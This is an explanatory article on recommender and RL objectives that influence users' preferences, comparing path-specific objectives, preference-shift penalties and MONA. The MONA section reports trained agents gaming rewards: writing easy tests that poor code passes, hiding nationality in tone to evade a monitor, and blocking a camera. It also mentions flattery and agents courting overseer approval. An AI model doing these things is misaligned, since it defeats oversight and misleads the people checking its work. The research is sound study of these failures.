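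Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested removing the incentive to influence users' interests, which they treated as the delicate part of the state, in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. Interests drifted more slowly, predictions stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated users always grow more interested in what they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and stability is hard to prove.

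It is also hard to know how preferences would have developed under the default. Experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Designers therefore need a simulator or an approximation, such as holding preferences at their current values.

Designers must also decide which parts of the state to treat as delicate. If the news app's designers treat the user's trust as delicate, the app uses misleading headlines, because it ignores the damage they do to that trust and 0.6 is more than 0.4. If the piano app's designers treat the enjoyment of reading music as delicate, the app stops assigning exercises.

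### Penalties for shifting preferences

A third approach keeps the effects in the objective but penalises those that move people away from a chosen reference. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) fits a model to past recommendations and clicks to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. It then scores the items users choose against three sets of preferences: their current ones, which gives the usual measure of engagement, their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

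They compared four recommenders on simulated users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users chose items worth about zero when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though much less. The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30 per cent.

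Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences make more predictable choices and bring more engagement, which means a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The results show that a far-sighted agent will exploit this opportunity if it exists, but they don't show that it exists with real users. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks, because a company never observes preferences directly.

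A penalty of more than 0.31 for each step at which the user's tastes differ from the original ones is enough to stop the news app from showing gossip to a user with broad tastes. The same penalty would stop the piano app from teaching. If this kind of penalty were the only objective, it would reward a system for keeping people's preferences exactly as they are.

### Approval in place of later rewards

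Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short horizon with a person's view of the future. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier actions, so an agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of its steps one by one.

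This method can treat gossip and piano exercises differently. An overseer who sees no benefit in a gossip habit gives a gossip item an approval of 0, so the news story scores higher, 0.4 to 0.2. An overseer who values reading music might give an exercise an approval of 0.5, so the exercise scores higher, 0.7 to 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each, with the same rewards for both methods:

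- **Programming.** The model first writes tests for a programming task and then the code. It earns reward for correct tests, however simple, and for code that passes them. Ordinary training led it to write simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications.** The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the right decision always matches nationality but matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality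 did not affect its performance, which was about the best possible without that information.
- **A camera and two boxes.** On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA it pushed in a single box, as intended.

In all three, ordinary training taught the agent to interfere with how later steps earn reward. None contains a person whose tastes change, so the results support using MONA against preference shifts only by analogy. The monitor also had less effect on the loan result than one might expect. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinarily trained model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention it.

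The approval must come from the overseer's judgement, not from observed results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and hidden nationality signals returned when the approval depended on how good that decision was. In the news app, an overseer who used the extra later clicks as the approval would give each gossip item +0.9, and gossip would score higher, 1.1 to 0.4.

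MONA does not prevent actions that earn undeserved reward in a single step. The programming agent could still write code that returns the expected answers to its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter its users. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions.

Another drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. In 2025 they advised developers to try closer monitoring before MONA, which they intended for much more capable systems.

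The table applies each method to the three constructed cases. It assumes that the designers treat tastes as delicate but not trust, and that the penalty applies only to changes in taste:

| Method | Gossip | Piano exercises | Misleading headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Path-specific objective, γ = 0.9 | No | No | No |
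| Penalty of 0.35 per step, γ = 0.9 | No | No | No |
| MONA | Overseer decides | Overseer decides | Overseer decides |

### Which preferences should judge the result

To call the gossip policy bad, we have to judge it by some set of preferences, and the policy changes the user's. The problem follows from four premises:

1. The return adds up one evaluation for each step.
2. When the reward comes from a person's reaction, each evaluation depends on a set of preferences.
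3. The policy affects which preferences the person comes to have.
4. The preferences that the person could have disagree about which policy is best.

It follows that somebody must choose which preferences to use before the return can rank the policies. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under all the preferences that a person could come to have. The discount factor can't settle the matter, because it assigns weights to dates and not to sets of preferences. For the news app with γ = 0.9, three possible standards give:

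| Preferences used to evaluate every step | Always news | Always gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the start | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Those the user has at that step | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Those the user ends up with | 4.0 | 8.0 |

For every discount factor γ, news is better under the user's initial preferences and gossip is better under the final ones. The choice of γ affects the ranking only in the middle row.

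Including tastes in the state, as the example did at first, gives an ordinary decision process with a well-defined optimal policy, but it amounts to choosing the standard in the middle row. A designer could also reject the second premise and reward something other than people's reactions, such as their health. The designer, instead of the user, would then be choosing the standard. If the fourth premise is false, the same policy is best under all the standards, so the choice does no harm.

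Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious weakness in each. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come closest to the standard based on current preferences, which rewards the system for changing people. Training a language model on people's judgements of finished replies is closer to the standard based on final preferences, because the model earns more reward if reading a reply leads the person to prefer it.

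Optimising for people's initial preferences can lock them in, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he likes, it will keep him a believer and even reconvert him if he changes his mind. It can also lead people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because his original self would have approved.

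Judging the system by the preferences people would have developed without it allows for natural change, but ignores improvements that only the system could bring about. Idealised preferences, such as those a person would have without errors of reasoning, would be a better standard in principle. However, someone has to decide what they are, and pursuing them can still change the person's actual preferences for the worse.

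The most cautious standard accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If showing news counts as doing nothing, this rules out gossip, which scores 2.0 under the user's original tastes while news scores 4.0. But it also rules out the piano exercises, because the numbers are the same in that example. In many problems, only doing nothing would pass.

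### Influence that people may want

People use some services, such as educational software and therapy chatbots, partly because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Charlie who starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he approves of. A chatbot that maximises reward as judged by his initial preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

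Whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate may depend on how it comes about. A piano student might be glad to acquire a taste for Bach through lessons but object to acquiring the same taste because an app hid all other music. A reward based only on the student's final tastes can't distinguish these cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest making the reward depend on the change from one set of preferences to another, which their own model does not do explicitly. But people can change their minds about which changes they welcome, and a system might influence those views too.

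Philosophers still disagree about which changes of preference are legitimate. But people manage to teach and advise each other in ways that most find acceptable, so Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to do the same.
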